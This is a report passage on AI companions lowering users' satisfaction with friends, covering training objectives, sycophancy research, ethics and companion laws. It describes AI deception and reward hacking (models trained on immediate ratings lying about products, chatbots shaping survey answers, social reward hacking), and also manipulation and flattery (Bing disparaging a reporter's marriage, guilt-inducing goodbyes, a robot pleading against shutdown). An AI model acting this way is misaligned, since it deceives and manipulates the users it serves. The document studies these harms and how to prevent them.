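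Records of experiments would be the most valuable. Meta and Chai have compared versions of their chatbots on randomly chosen users to see which version kept people talking. If the companies added a few questions about a friend before and after, the same tests could measure how comparison harm differs between versions. Measuring the total effect would still require a control group without the chatbot. Detecting a large drop in scores in one extra user per hundred takes about 8,200 answers per group. If only 3% of people reply, as in one of the large studies of gamers, the company would have to invite about 270,000 users of each version. A platform with 20 million users could do that quickly, but no university could recruit that many people for a trial.

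## Training objectives that would avoid the harm

A company that could measure whether its chatbot made users' friends seem worse could also train the chatbot not to. Most companies now reward replies that people like immediately. They could instead collect ratings later, reward lasting well-being, penalize harm outside the conversation, or train the chatbot to follow written principles about its users' other relationships. Researchers and companies have tried some version of each, but their tests have mostly measured what chatbots write, not what users think of their friends.

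### Ratings given in hindsight

Immediate ratings can reward a chatbot for lying. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and a shopping chatbot knows that the store has none. The customer will like the conversation better if the chatbot claims that two of the store's televisions are 8K, but will be disappointed when the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that small language models trained on ratings from the end of the conversation learned to make false claims like this.

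They also trained models on hindsight ratings. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product, found out whether it met the requirement, and only then rated the conversation. Because the outcome was simulated, nobody had to wait for a delivery. The simulated outcome can even be wrong, as long as the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

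Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was right | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The honest chatbot was almost as popular at first and much more popular later. That is encouraging, but companionship is a harder case. A customer who wants an 8K television can check whether he got one, and his requirement stays the same throughout. A man looking back on three months with a companion has no such fact to check. If his friends now bore him, he may rate the companion more highly because of it. Simulation is also harder, because a language model would have to predict how months of conversation affect a friendship, and researchers still disagree about whether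 chatbots make the average user lonelier.

### Rewards for how users feel later

A company could reward a model directly for improving users' well-being. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, notes that this can require making users uncomfortable or disagreeing with them in the moment. But long-term outcomes come too late to be used to score each reply.

Simulated users can provide a faster signal. *MICA* (2026) describes a method for training emotional-support chatbots in which three numbers represent the empathy a simulated user still needs. At (0, 0, 0), the user needs nothing more. The reward for a reply is how much closer it brings the user to that point. If a reply moves the user from (0, 3, 4) to (0, 3, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reward is 2.

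This reward could make comparison harm worse. A chatbot would score highest by meeting all of a user's needs for empathy itself. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people were less satisfied with others when the AI understood them almost as well as their friends did. Researchers could add friends to the simulation, but they would need to know how a real person's feelings about friends change, which is what they are trying to find out.

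A company could instead survey a sample of real users after three months, train a model to predict their answers from their conversations, and use its predictions as the reward. But the model would learn correlations that aren't causal. For example, people who often mention a sister may be happier because they have a sister they like, and a chatbot trained on the predictions might learn to bring up sisters. It is safer to randomly assign users to whole styles of conversation and compare the results.

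### Putting a price on ordinary life

Suppose a company tests two styles in this way. Users rate style A at 8.0 out of 10 per session, but it lowers their satisfaction with ordinary life by 0.2 points. They rate style B at 7.4, and it changes nothing else. The company could choose between them with this objective:

objective = rating + k × change in ordinary-life satisfaction

Style A scores 8.0 − 0.2k and style B scores 7.4, so B scores higher once k exceeds 3. Here k is the number of points of enjoyment per session that the company would give up to prevent a one-point drop in its users' satisfaction with everything else. Training on ratings alone amounts to setting k at 0.

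The company would set k, and it earns money from users' sessions with the chatbot, not from their time with friends. k could instead be the ratio of a user's hours of ordinary life to their hours with the companion. For someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and spends h of them with the companion, that ratio is (16 − h) / h. At 75 minutes a day, the reported average on Character.AI, k is about 12 and B wins easily. But for anyone who spends more than four hours a day with the companion, k is below 3 and A wins. The rule would therefore give the harmful style to the heaviest users, because they spend the fewest hours in ordinary life.

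Users could also set k themselves. A widower with no family nearby might reasonably choose a lower value than a married man with three children. They should choose before they start using the system, because someone who already finds his friends dull will set k lower.

Even if the company chose k perfectly, it would still be unsure which style to use, because it has to estimate the drop of 0.2. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a trial with 880 people per style would only narrow the drop to between about 0.06 and 0.34. The value of k above which B would score higher could then be anywhere from 1.8 to 10.

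A penalty for dependence is easier to apply because a company can judge each reply without waiting for surveys. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5 to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Clinicians helped by writing ideal replies and rating the chatbot's answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), replies that broke the company's rules on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in actual use. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% on a set of over 1,000 difficult conversations.

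The second result probably overstates the improvement because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they judged.

A chatbot can follow these rules and still encourage comparison. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a user who says he prefers talking to AI that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", then asks what makes talking to it easier or better than talking to people. The question might help him understand himself, but it also invites him to list his friends' faults.

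### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a chatbot should treat users' other relationships and train it on examples that match that description. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document to create training data and rank replies (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

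The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse \[it\] on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not out of compulsion.

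OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can override most instructions, partly because OpenAI wants to avoid paternalism. But in October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" at the highest level, which nobody can override. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, says the section is meant to keep people connected to the wider world and to avoid patterns that encourage isolation or emotional reliance. A developer who builds a companion on an OpenAI model should therefore be unable to make it talk users out of seeing their friends. For users under 18, OpenAI also instructs the model to encourage offline relationships, according to the company's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*.

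Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the opposite, and that a model that behaves well on its training examples may behave differently in a new situation. Recent models from both companies also failed some of the checks in Huang and colleagues' deliberately difficult test.

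The wording also leaves open what counts as a benefit. OpenAI says it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but people disagree about whether an hour with a companion is beneficial. Anthropic leaves the answer to the user's own reflection, which works well for someone who wants code. But a man who has spent a year with a companion may reflect carefully and endorse his reliance on it because his friends now bore him, even though the same prospect might have horrified him a year earlier.

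### When a chatbot changes what its user wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that this problem affects every objective they could think of. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed. They instead write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the designer has to decide which version of the person should judge those actions.

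Suppose a man's enjoyment of an evening is at first 7 out of 10 with friends and 5 with his AI companion. If he stays in with the companion for two evenings, his tastes change, and his enjoyment becomes 8 with the companion and only 4 with friends. For the next ten evenings, the companion can encourage him either to go out or to stay in.

| Whose tastes count | Total if he goes out | Total if he stays in |
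|---|---|---|
| His original tastes, R_θ₀ | 70 | 50 |
| His tastes each evening, R_θₜ | 70 | 74 |
| His tastes at the end, R_θ_H | 70 | 80 |

A companion trained on his ratings each evening would keep him at home, because the eight good evenings outweigh the two poor ones. Ratings given at the end favor staying in even more strongly, which is a problem for hindsight ratings whenever the companion can change the user's tastes. Over five evenings, his nightly ratings would total 35 for going out and 34 for staying in, so a companion that planned less far ahead would send him out. But a system trained to ignore the future would not learn to avoid harm that appears later. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but loses readers' trust over time.

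Only the original tastes favor his friends in every case. But a chatbot that always served people's original tastes would hold them to their old mistakes. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants learned from a companion that a boyfriend ought to listen, and judged by her original tastes, that lesson might have counted as a loss. Serving a person's original wishes can also make them miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an AI that served his original wish would keep him writing.

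A company could instead judge a companion by the tastes people would have had without the AI. It could estimate those tastes from a control group. This would guard against most unwanted influence, but it would also give up any good influence the companion might have.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective allows the AI to act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to having no AI, which in many situations means doing nothing. This objective is still a useful guide for companions. The man would probably welcome company at three in the morning, when his friends are asleep, both before and after his tastes changed. His earlier and later selves disagree only about evenings when he could be out with his friends.

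People can also want two things at once, even if the AI changes neither. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose users act partly on impulse. In the model, some users have long sessions and get very little from them. Whether more engagement makes users happier depends on what the platform changed to get it.

Users might try to teach the system what they really want by turning down some of what it offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows how hard this is. Suppose a user's late-night chats with a companion last 30 minutes, and the short, practical chats he values more last 10. If he always accepts the practical chats, he must turn down more than two thirds of the late-night ones before a system that maximizes time would favor the practical ones. Users who need the system's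 help are unlikely to have that much self-control.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to companionship. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean making an AI serve a person's goals while taking into account that the relationship itself changes those goals. It begins with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and realized that he enjoyed talking to it more than to "99% of people". He hadn't wanted this to happen, and as far as anyone knows, the system's designers hadn't either.

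Kirk and colleagues call the general danger social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to change what people want or how they see things, gaining short-term reward while harming their long-term well-being. To avoid it, designers have to decide how to weigh a user's present wishes against his future ones, how to keep his choices his own, and how to balance his relationship with the companion against his relationships with other people. Kirk and colleagues don't offer a formula for these decisions, but they recommend studying real relationships over time and building tools that help users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse.

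### Making chatbots less flattering

Researchers have made more progress on sycophancy, which is easier to test because it appears in the replies. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, train a model to consider people outside the conversation. Suppose a man asks whether he can refuse to help his brother move house. A frozen copy of the model lists the people his decision affects, such as the brother. The model in training writes several replies, some of them from those people's points of view. The frozen copy then judges whether the man and each person listed could accept each reply. Training favors replies that all of them could accept over replies that at least one of them could not.

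| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a user whom other readers judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides when each describes the same quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsement, on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

These are large improvements, although the trained model still told about a third of the users who were in the wrong that they weren't at fault. The method needs no human labels, and training data made with a small model also worked for a model four times as large. Models sometimes answered as the brother and described their own hurt feelings, but an extra round of training fixed this odd side effect.

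Making chatbots less flattering should help reduce the harm from comparison, because only the flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial lowered participants' satisfaction with other people. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test their models on users, and a frank chatbot may still be easier to talk to than a friend.

Simpler methods have mixed results. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having a model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the model still responded to real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give in may also fail to change its mind when it should. Warning labels are weaker still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite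 research in which labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but didn't reliably reduce its influence on them.

Changing the reward may not be enough. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced three open models through each stage of training and found that sycophancy was usually well established before any training on people's preferences began. It came from the text the models first learned to predict and from the example replies they were trained on next. Preference training can still make it worse, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o, but a company that fixed only its reward would start with a model that already flatters people.

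No one seems to have run the most relevant trial, which would test a companion that encourages people to see their friends. Guingrich and Graziano tested ordinary Replika, and Li and colleagues tested a chatbot meant to give support. Researchers could give some users a companion that asks about their friends, suggests calling them and ends the chat when the user has plans. A second group would get the same companion without these features, and a third would get no companion. The encouragement might backfire, because a lonely person who is asked "have you tried calling someone?" every night could feel brushed off.

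### Coldness, paternalism and rivals

Making a chatbot colder may be the simplest way to make it less flattering, but it would be a poor solution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic. In Kirk's month-long trial, however, colder chatbots were no better for emotional health. A cold companion would make friends seem better only because the companion was bad company, and that wouldn't help someone who has nobody else.

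Principles that favor human contact can also become paternalistic. Some relationships are bad for people, and a chatbot that always recommended talking things over would have given poor advice to the man in Chen and Hiniker's study whose girlfriend objected to him talking to anyone. Askell and colleagues see a further risk in training a model to follow a rule such as always recommending professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person. They think the model might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and then behave that way elsewhere. They prefer to train judgment, but good judgment is harder for outsiders to check than compliance with a rule.

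An objective that includes survey answers rewards the chatbot for influencing them. It could praise a user's friends shortly before the survey, which could raise his rating of them without making him enjoy their company more. It could also drive away users who would give low ratings. Suppose 80 of 100 users rate their ordinary lives at 7 and the other 20 at 4, for an average of 6.4. If half of the unhappy users stop answering, the average rises to about 6.7. That increase is larger than the drop caused by style A, so the harmful style could look harmless. Researchers outside the company could run the surveys, follow up with users who leave, and check the ratings against users' moods and choices, which are harder to influence.

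Finally, users may prefer the product that harms them, as Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison and the protests over GPT-4o suggest. OpenAI even counts on competition for users when it gives developers broad freedom, since it assumes that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market".

If a company switches from style A to style B and some users leave for a rival that offers A, the switch still helps everyone who stays. But if the rival's chatbot lowers satisfaction by 0.5 instead of 0.2, the switch does more harm than good once over 40% of users leave. The company might lose fewer users than it fears, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit. A less compelling companion might therefore keep some of its customers longer. Chai's 30-day test and Meta's week-long ones were too short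 to show whether this happens.

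## What designers owe their users, and what the law requires

An AI companion that doesn't interfere with its users' friendships may earn less than one that does. Whether a company builds it anyway depends on what the company thinks it owes its users and what the law requires.

Lowering someone's satisfaction with ordinary life doesn't always wrong them. Suppose a man makes a new friend who is funnier and kinder than anyone else he knows, and his old friends start to bore him. He may end up worse off, but the new friend has done nothing wrong. If a chatbot has the same effect and its maker is to blame, it must be for some further reason.

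### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes in her brain would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a world that people didn't make. If he was right, someone's life can go badly in ways she never feels.

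People may also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their life outside it, almost half chose to stay.

In Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, customers leave the tank every two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose their next experiences. He dismissed any distress they might feel then because it would be brief compared with the bliss. But most users of AI companions spend nearly all day away from them, so the effect on those hours could easily matter more than the pleasure of the conversation.

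In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects and that people can live meaningful lives among them. People in a virtual world make real choices, often in the company of others, whereas Nozick's experience machine runs a program that its customer chose beforehand. If Chalmers is right, a man who would rather meet his friends in VR than in a pub needn't be making a mistake, and nobody wrongs him by building a place he prefers.

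This defense works less well for companions. The conversation is real, but a friend's company is valuable partly because she cares about the man and could have spent the evening elsewhere. If a companion says it missed him, that is probably false. Knox and colleagues suggest that companions might one day offer healthier relationships than people can. They also question whether society should accept the near-complete replacement of human relationships, even if some measures of well-being rose. Nozick's argument gives a reason not to accept it. But he and Chalmers are both writing about life inside the machine, including what it lacks and what it can contain. They could still agree that it is bad if the machine makes the rest of the day worse.

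### Comparisons that inform and comparisons that spoil

One woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews learned from an AI companion that a boyfriend ought to listen. Another participant came to want a partner who was "a little more obedient". Both had become harder to please, but only the first had learned something about how people could treat her.

One way to distinguish such cases is to ask what the lower opinion depends on. A man may think less of his girlfriend because she mocks him, which is something she does and could stop doing. But if he thinks less of her because she takes an hour to answer, his opinion depends mostly on the chatbot having no job and never sleeping, so he has learned nothing about her from the comparison.

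Some cases are harder, such as when a companion might lead a man to notice that his marriage has been unhappy for years. If he leaves and is content five years later, the comparison revealed a bad situation. It probably spoiled a tolerable one if he finds every later partner disappointing too. Designers could not know in advance which would happen, so they could not follow a duty never to lower anyone's opinion of a partner. Such a duty would also keep some people from learning something useful. Duties make more sense when they apply to particular features, such as flattery.

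Knox and colleagues' definition of harm suits this approach. They count a user as harmed if he is worse off overall than he would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A widower might be happier with a flattering companion than with none and still have a complaint, if the flattery turned him against his daughter and a franker companion wouldn't have. They also say that merely failing to benefit someone isn't harm. This is hard to reconcile with their second comparison, because a user could count as worse off just because a better design would have pleased him more. The second comparison works best for features that make something worse.

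By this definition, Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial used the right comparison for judging whether flattery is a design fault, even though it had no matching result for people without a chatbot.

### Grounds for a duty

Manipulation is the easiest ground to defend. It means influencing people in ways that bypass their judgment, as companions do when they make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Knox and colleagues recall that in 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him. When he replied that he was happily married, it insisted that he and his wife had just had a "boring valentine's day dinner together". This was a clear attempt to make his marriage seem worse by comparison. Nobody at Microsoft seems to have wanted it, but a company becomes responsible for such replies if it finds them and does not stop them.

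Yet comparison harm doesn't require manipulation, because an honest companion could make friends seem slow just by being patient and quick.

A duty based on foreseeable harm covers more cases. Since 2026, companies have had evidence that flattery can slightly lower people's satisfaction with others, although nobody knows how large the effect is for someone who talks to a companion for hours every night. A company that never asks users about their friends can easily say it foresaw nothing, so companies should also have a duty to check for harm. They can't have a duty to prevent every foreseeable fall in satisfaction, because the funny new friend could have foreseen one too and had no duty to prevent it. The duty should also depend on what users would lose if the company removed the cause of the harm. They would lose little of value if training greatly reduced flattery, but a companion without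 patience would be useless to them.

Companies also have a stronger duty toward vulnerable people. A salesman who seeks out the recently bereaved behaves worse than one who sells the same thing to everybody. Companion apps attract lonely people without seeking them out, and there is only limited evidence that lonely people respond more strongly. But the same effect can harm them more, because a man who drifts away from his only friend has nobody left. A company exploits this vulnerability if it profits from finding such people and treating them differently. Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest that training a model on user approval could lead it to do this without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

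Failure to warn matters here because users can hardly tell what is causing the harm. But a warning might do some of the damage. People already expect contrast to affect them more than it does, so a notice that "your friends may seem dull after using this product" could persuade someone to skip a dinner he would have enjoyed. It would be safer to tell users how the product works, for instance that its makers trained it on people's approval and that it tends to take the user's side. Even that may not be enough, since labels haven't reliably reduced the influence of sycophantic chatbots.

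### Free choice, isolated users and novels

Defenders of companions can reply that adults are entitled to choose their own company. Nozick would have agreed. He thought people had good reasons not to enter his experience machine, but he defended a minimal state that would leave the choice to them. Respect for free choice is a good argument against limiting how enjoyable a companion can be, but it hardly excuses dishonesty or a difficult exit, because people need honesty and an easy exit to choose freely.

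Isolated people might also lose a lot if companies made companions worse. Knox and colleagues describe ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older people make video calls and exchange messages with relatives, and Pengu, an app in which two people look after a virtual pet together. They also cite research in which people supporting each other wrote more empathetic messages with help from an AI. A rule that discouraged AI companionship in general might remove such products, even though they could bring people closer to each other. But a housebound man loses nothing if his companion doesn't plead with him to stay when he wants to go to bed, and he may benefit more than anyone from being told in advance that the service is closing.

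A tougher objection is that novels and films can also make ordinary life feel worse by comparison, so chatbots should be allowed to do the same. In Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, romantic novels help make Emma's husband and village seem unbearably dull to her, yet few readers conclude that the novelists owed her a warning.

The objection succeeds against any general duty not to make products more appealing than ordinary life, but it is weaker against duties about how a product responds to its user. A novelist writes the same book for every reader and can't see which sentence made Emma sigh. The novel also ends, and Emma can discuss it with other readers. An AI companion can adapt to one lonely person every evening, and its training can select whatever keeps that person using it. These differences are a matter of degree, since television writers also study their audiences, and a long-running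 online game falls between a novel and a companion.

### Duties that follow

Several concrete duties follow, but only one has evidence that it would reduce comparison harm.

| Duty | Evidence | What it would mainly reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid flattery | A randomized trial in which flattery lowered satisfaction with other people | Comparison harm |
| Let users leave without pressure | Experiments in which manipulative replies prolonged conversations | Lost time |
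| Don't simulate need | An experiment with a pleading robot, and users' accounts of guilt | Guilt and lost time |
| Give notice before changing or withdrawing a companion | Distress after sudden changes, but no trial of notice | Grief |
| Test effects over months | Faults that short tests missed | Any harm the tests measure |
| Plan an ending to the relationship | None from AI companions | Unknown |

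An honest exit means that when a user says "good night", the companion replies with something like "good night". For a headset, it might also mean returning the user to the room gradually, though nobody has shown that this helps.

Knox and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the case against simulated need. A small humanoid robot fearfully objected to some participants switching it off. Those participants left it on more often than people whose robot didn't object, and many explained that they felt compassion for it. Knox and colleagues therefore want companions to avoid expressing fear or suffering by default. But this advice seems to conflict with some of their other suggestions, such as a companion that feels calm when its user sees friends, wants time to itself, or desires a dignified end once its work is done. Those are simulated feelings too, even if they serve the user better,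 and a companion could have the same effect by saying "Enjoy your evening" without expressing any feelings of its own.

Planned endings are the most speculative proposal. Virtual pets called Tamagotchis upset many children in the 1990s when they died of neglect. In a later version, some that had received good care found a partner and moved away instead. Knox and colleagues think companions could leave in a similarly cheerful way. An adult might not find this cheerful, particularly if he talked to no one else. Letting users choose an ending in advance would be less risky than imposing one.

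Knox and colleagues recommend that companies publish a plan at launch for what happens if they close. Users might be able to export a companion to another service, or insurance might keep the servers running for a while. The company could also release its code or hand the service to a steward. The Character.AI bankruptcy shows why users need such a plan, and why handing everything over isn't always good for them. A new owner who keeps the characters running may also acquire years of intimate conversations, so users should be able to delete theirs first. Advance notice of a closure may bring users' sadness forward without reducing it, but it gives them time to save what they want and say goodbye.

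Of the duties designers owe their users, long-term testing is the most likely to reveal whether a product makes ordinary life feel worse by comparison. Knox and colleagues ask companies to track signs such as social withdrawal, and want negative results from controlled evaluations to be published. To detect this harm, companies would also have to ask users how much they enjoy time with their friends.

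Companies could also let several people use a companion together, as Knox and colleagues suggest. A chatbot that ran a game at the dinner table wouldn't draw anyone away from the meal, and it would give friends an experience to talk about afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested whether sharing a companion protects friendships.

### How far the law goes

Most of these duties are still voluntary for products that adults use. The table lists the main laws and proceedings and shows how closely each addresses comparison harm.

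| Law or proceeding | Whom it mainly protects | Main concerns | Does it reach comparison harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Self-harm, disclosure, breaks | No |
| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Minors | Self-harm, dependence, flattery, long sessions | Some likely causes |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Everyone | Self-harm, disclosure | No |
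| New York's law on unsafe features, from January 2027 | Minors | Simulated relationships, flattery, self-harm | Some likely causes |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation, since February 2025 | Everyone | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Only in extreme cases |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Dependence, replacement of social contact, self-harm | Comes closest |
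| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, since September 2025 | Minors | Companies' testing and business practices | Could produce evidence |
| US lawsuits | Mostly minors and people in crisis | Suicide, violence, deception | Not so far |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition could include ChatGPT. It leaves out game characters that can talk only about the game, so the law doesn't cover most virtual worlds. The company that offers the chatbot must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break.

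Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, describes the bill as a response to the risk of emotional manipulation. But a companion can still manipulate users by begging them to stay, even if it reminds them that it is artificial.

California went further in September 2026 with Adam's Law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, explains that its name honors Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing the following with anyone under 18:

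- praising them excessively
- claiming a special understanding of them
- expressing romantic interest
- encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks

By default, chatbots will also forget earlier conversations, send no push notifications, and limit minors to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

The ban on excessive praise addresses the only cause of comparison harm that a trial has tested, and it applies even if nobody proves harm. But the assessments that companies must make before releasing a chatbot consider emotional harm only if it is severe, and a child who sues over emotional harm must show serious distress. Finding one's friends slightly dull wouldn't meet either standard. The law also requires independent safety audits from 2029, but exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032. That exemption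 probably covers most dedicated companion apps, but it doesn't cover OpenAI.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. It sets no start date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement rules do. Minors would apparently have fewer protections under these laws during those months.

New York's older law has a narrower definition. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) counts a system as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for research, efficiency or technical assistance, so a general chatbot may fall outside the definition even though many people use one for company. Operators must have a procedure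 for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires operators to tell users they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours after that.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. From January 1, 2027, companies may not offer minors any of 12 "unsafe" features. These include simulated friendship, emotional appeals, encouragement to self-isolate, and flattery of any kind. A chatbot also may not use personal information from an earlier session, so it couldn't ask a 16-year-old on Thursday how Tuesday's interview went. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to order a company to destroy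 unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

This would remove much of what makes a companion comparable to a friend. It may also deprive some teenagers of help, and courts may have to decide whether a ban on flattery violates the First Amendment. Adults can still have all of these features once a company has checked their age. Everyone Chen and Hiniker interviewed was an adult during their AI relationship, so neither state's rules on flattery would have protected them.

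### The European Union and China

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults as well. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, that harm can build up over time, and the company needn't have intended it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

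Suppose a companion pleads with a woman every night until she gives up her choir, loses touch with her friends there and becomes depressed. That might meet all the conditions. A man who freely chooses a companion and then finds his friends duller would have no case, because nobody manipulated him into a decision and the harm may be small. Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Whether loneliness counts as a social situation is unclear, and this ban also requires significant harm.

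Knox and colleagues doubt that companions would instead count as emotion-recognition systems, which the Act classifies as high-risk, because the rules for those systems mainly concern the use of faces and other biometric data to categorize people. If a companion is only a general-purpose model, fewer obligations apply.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, companies could not make it a design goal to replace social interaction or induce dependence. They also could not offer services that damage people's relationships with each other, a harm close to the subject of this report. Two of the duties described above would apply to users of any age. Companies would have to let people leave easily, and give notice or otherwise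 handle the matter properly when they withdraw a feature. The service would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

The draft had no legal force and didn't define "damage to a relationship." A regulator could apply that phrase to a chatbot that insults a user's wife, or to one that gives her good reasons to leave him. The ban on certain design goals would also be hard to apply to a company that trains its chatbot to win users' approval and makes them dependent as a side effect.

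### Inquiries and lawsuits

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. An inquiry like this could reveal any data the companies have on users' friendships, although this one's focus on minors makes it less likely to reveal data on adults.

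The best-known private lawsuit is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother in Florida sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

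Comparison harm would be much harder to take to court. Knox and colleagues explain that US law gives few remedies for purely emotional harm. A plaintiff would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe harm and that its conduct was intolerable in a civilized community. Courts had also mostly rejected comparable claims about video games, fast food and social media, often because the user already had problems or the risk was obvious. That record has become less reassuring for companies. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

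State consumer protection laws may offer a better route, because they prohibit unfair and deceptive practices and don't require physical injury. The eight states suing OpenAI are relying on these laws, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has protections for teenagers that many other products lack. The states don't allege that ChatGPT made users' friendships less satisfying by comparison, but the same laws might apply to a company that advertised a companion as good for friendships after its own tests had found that it harmed them.

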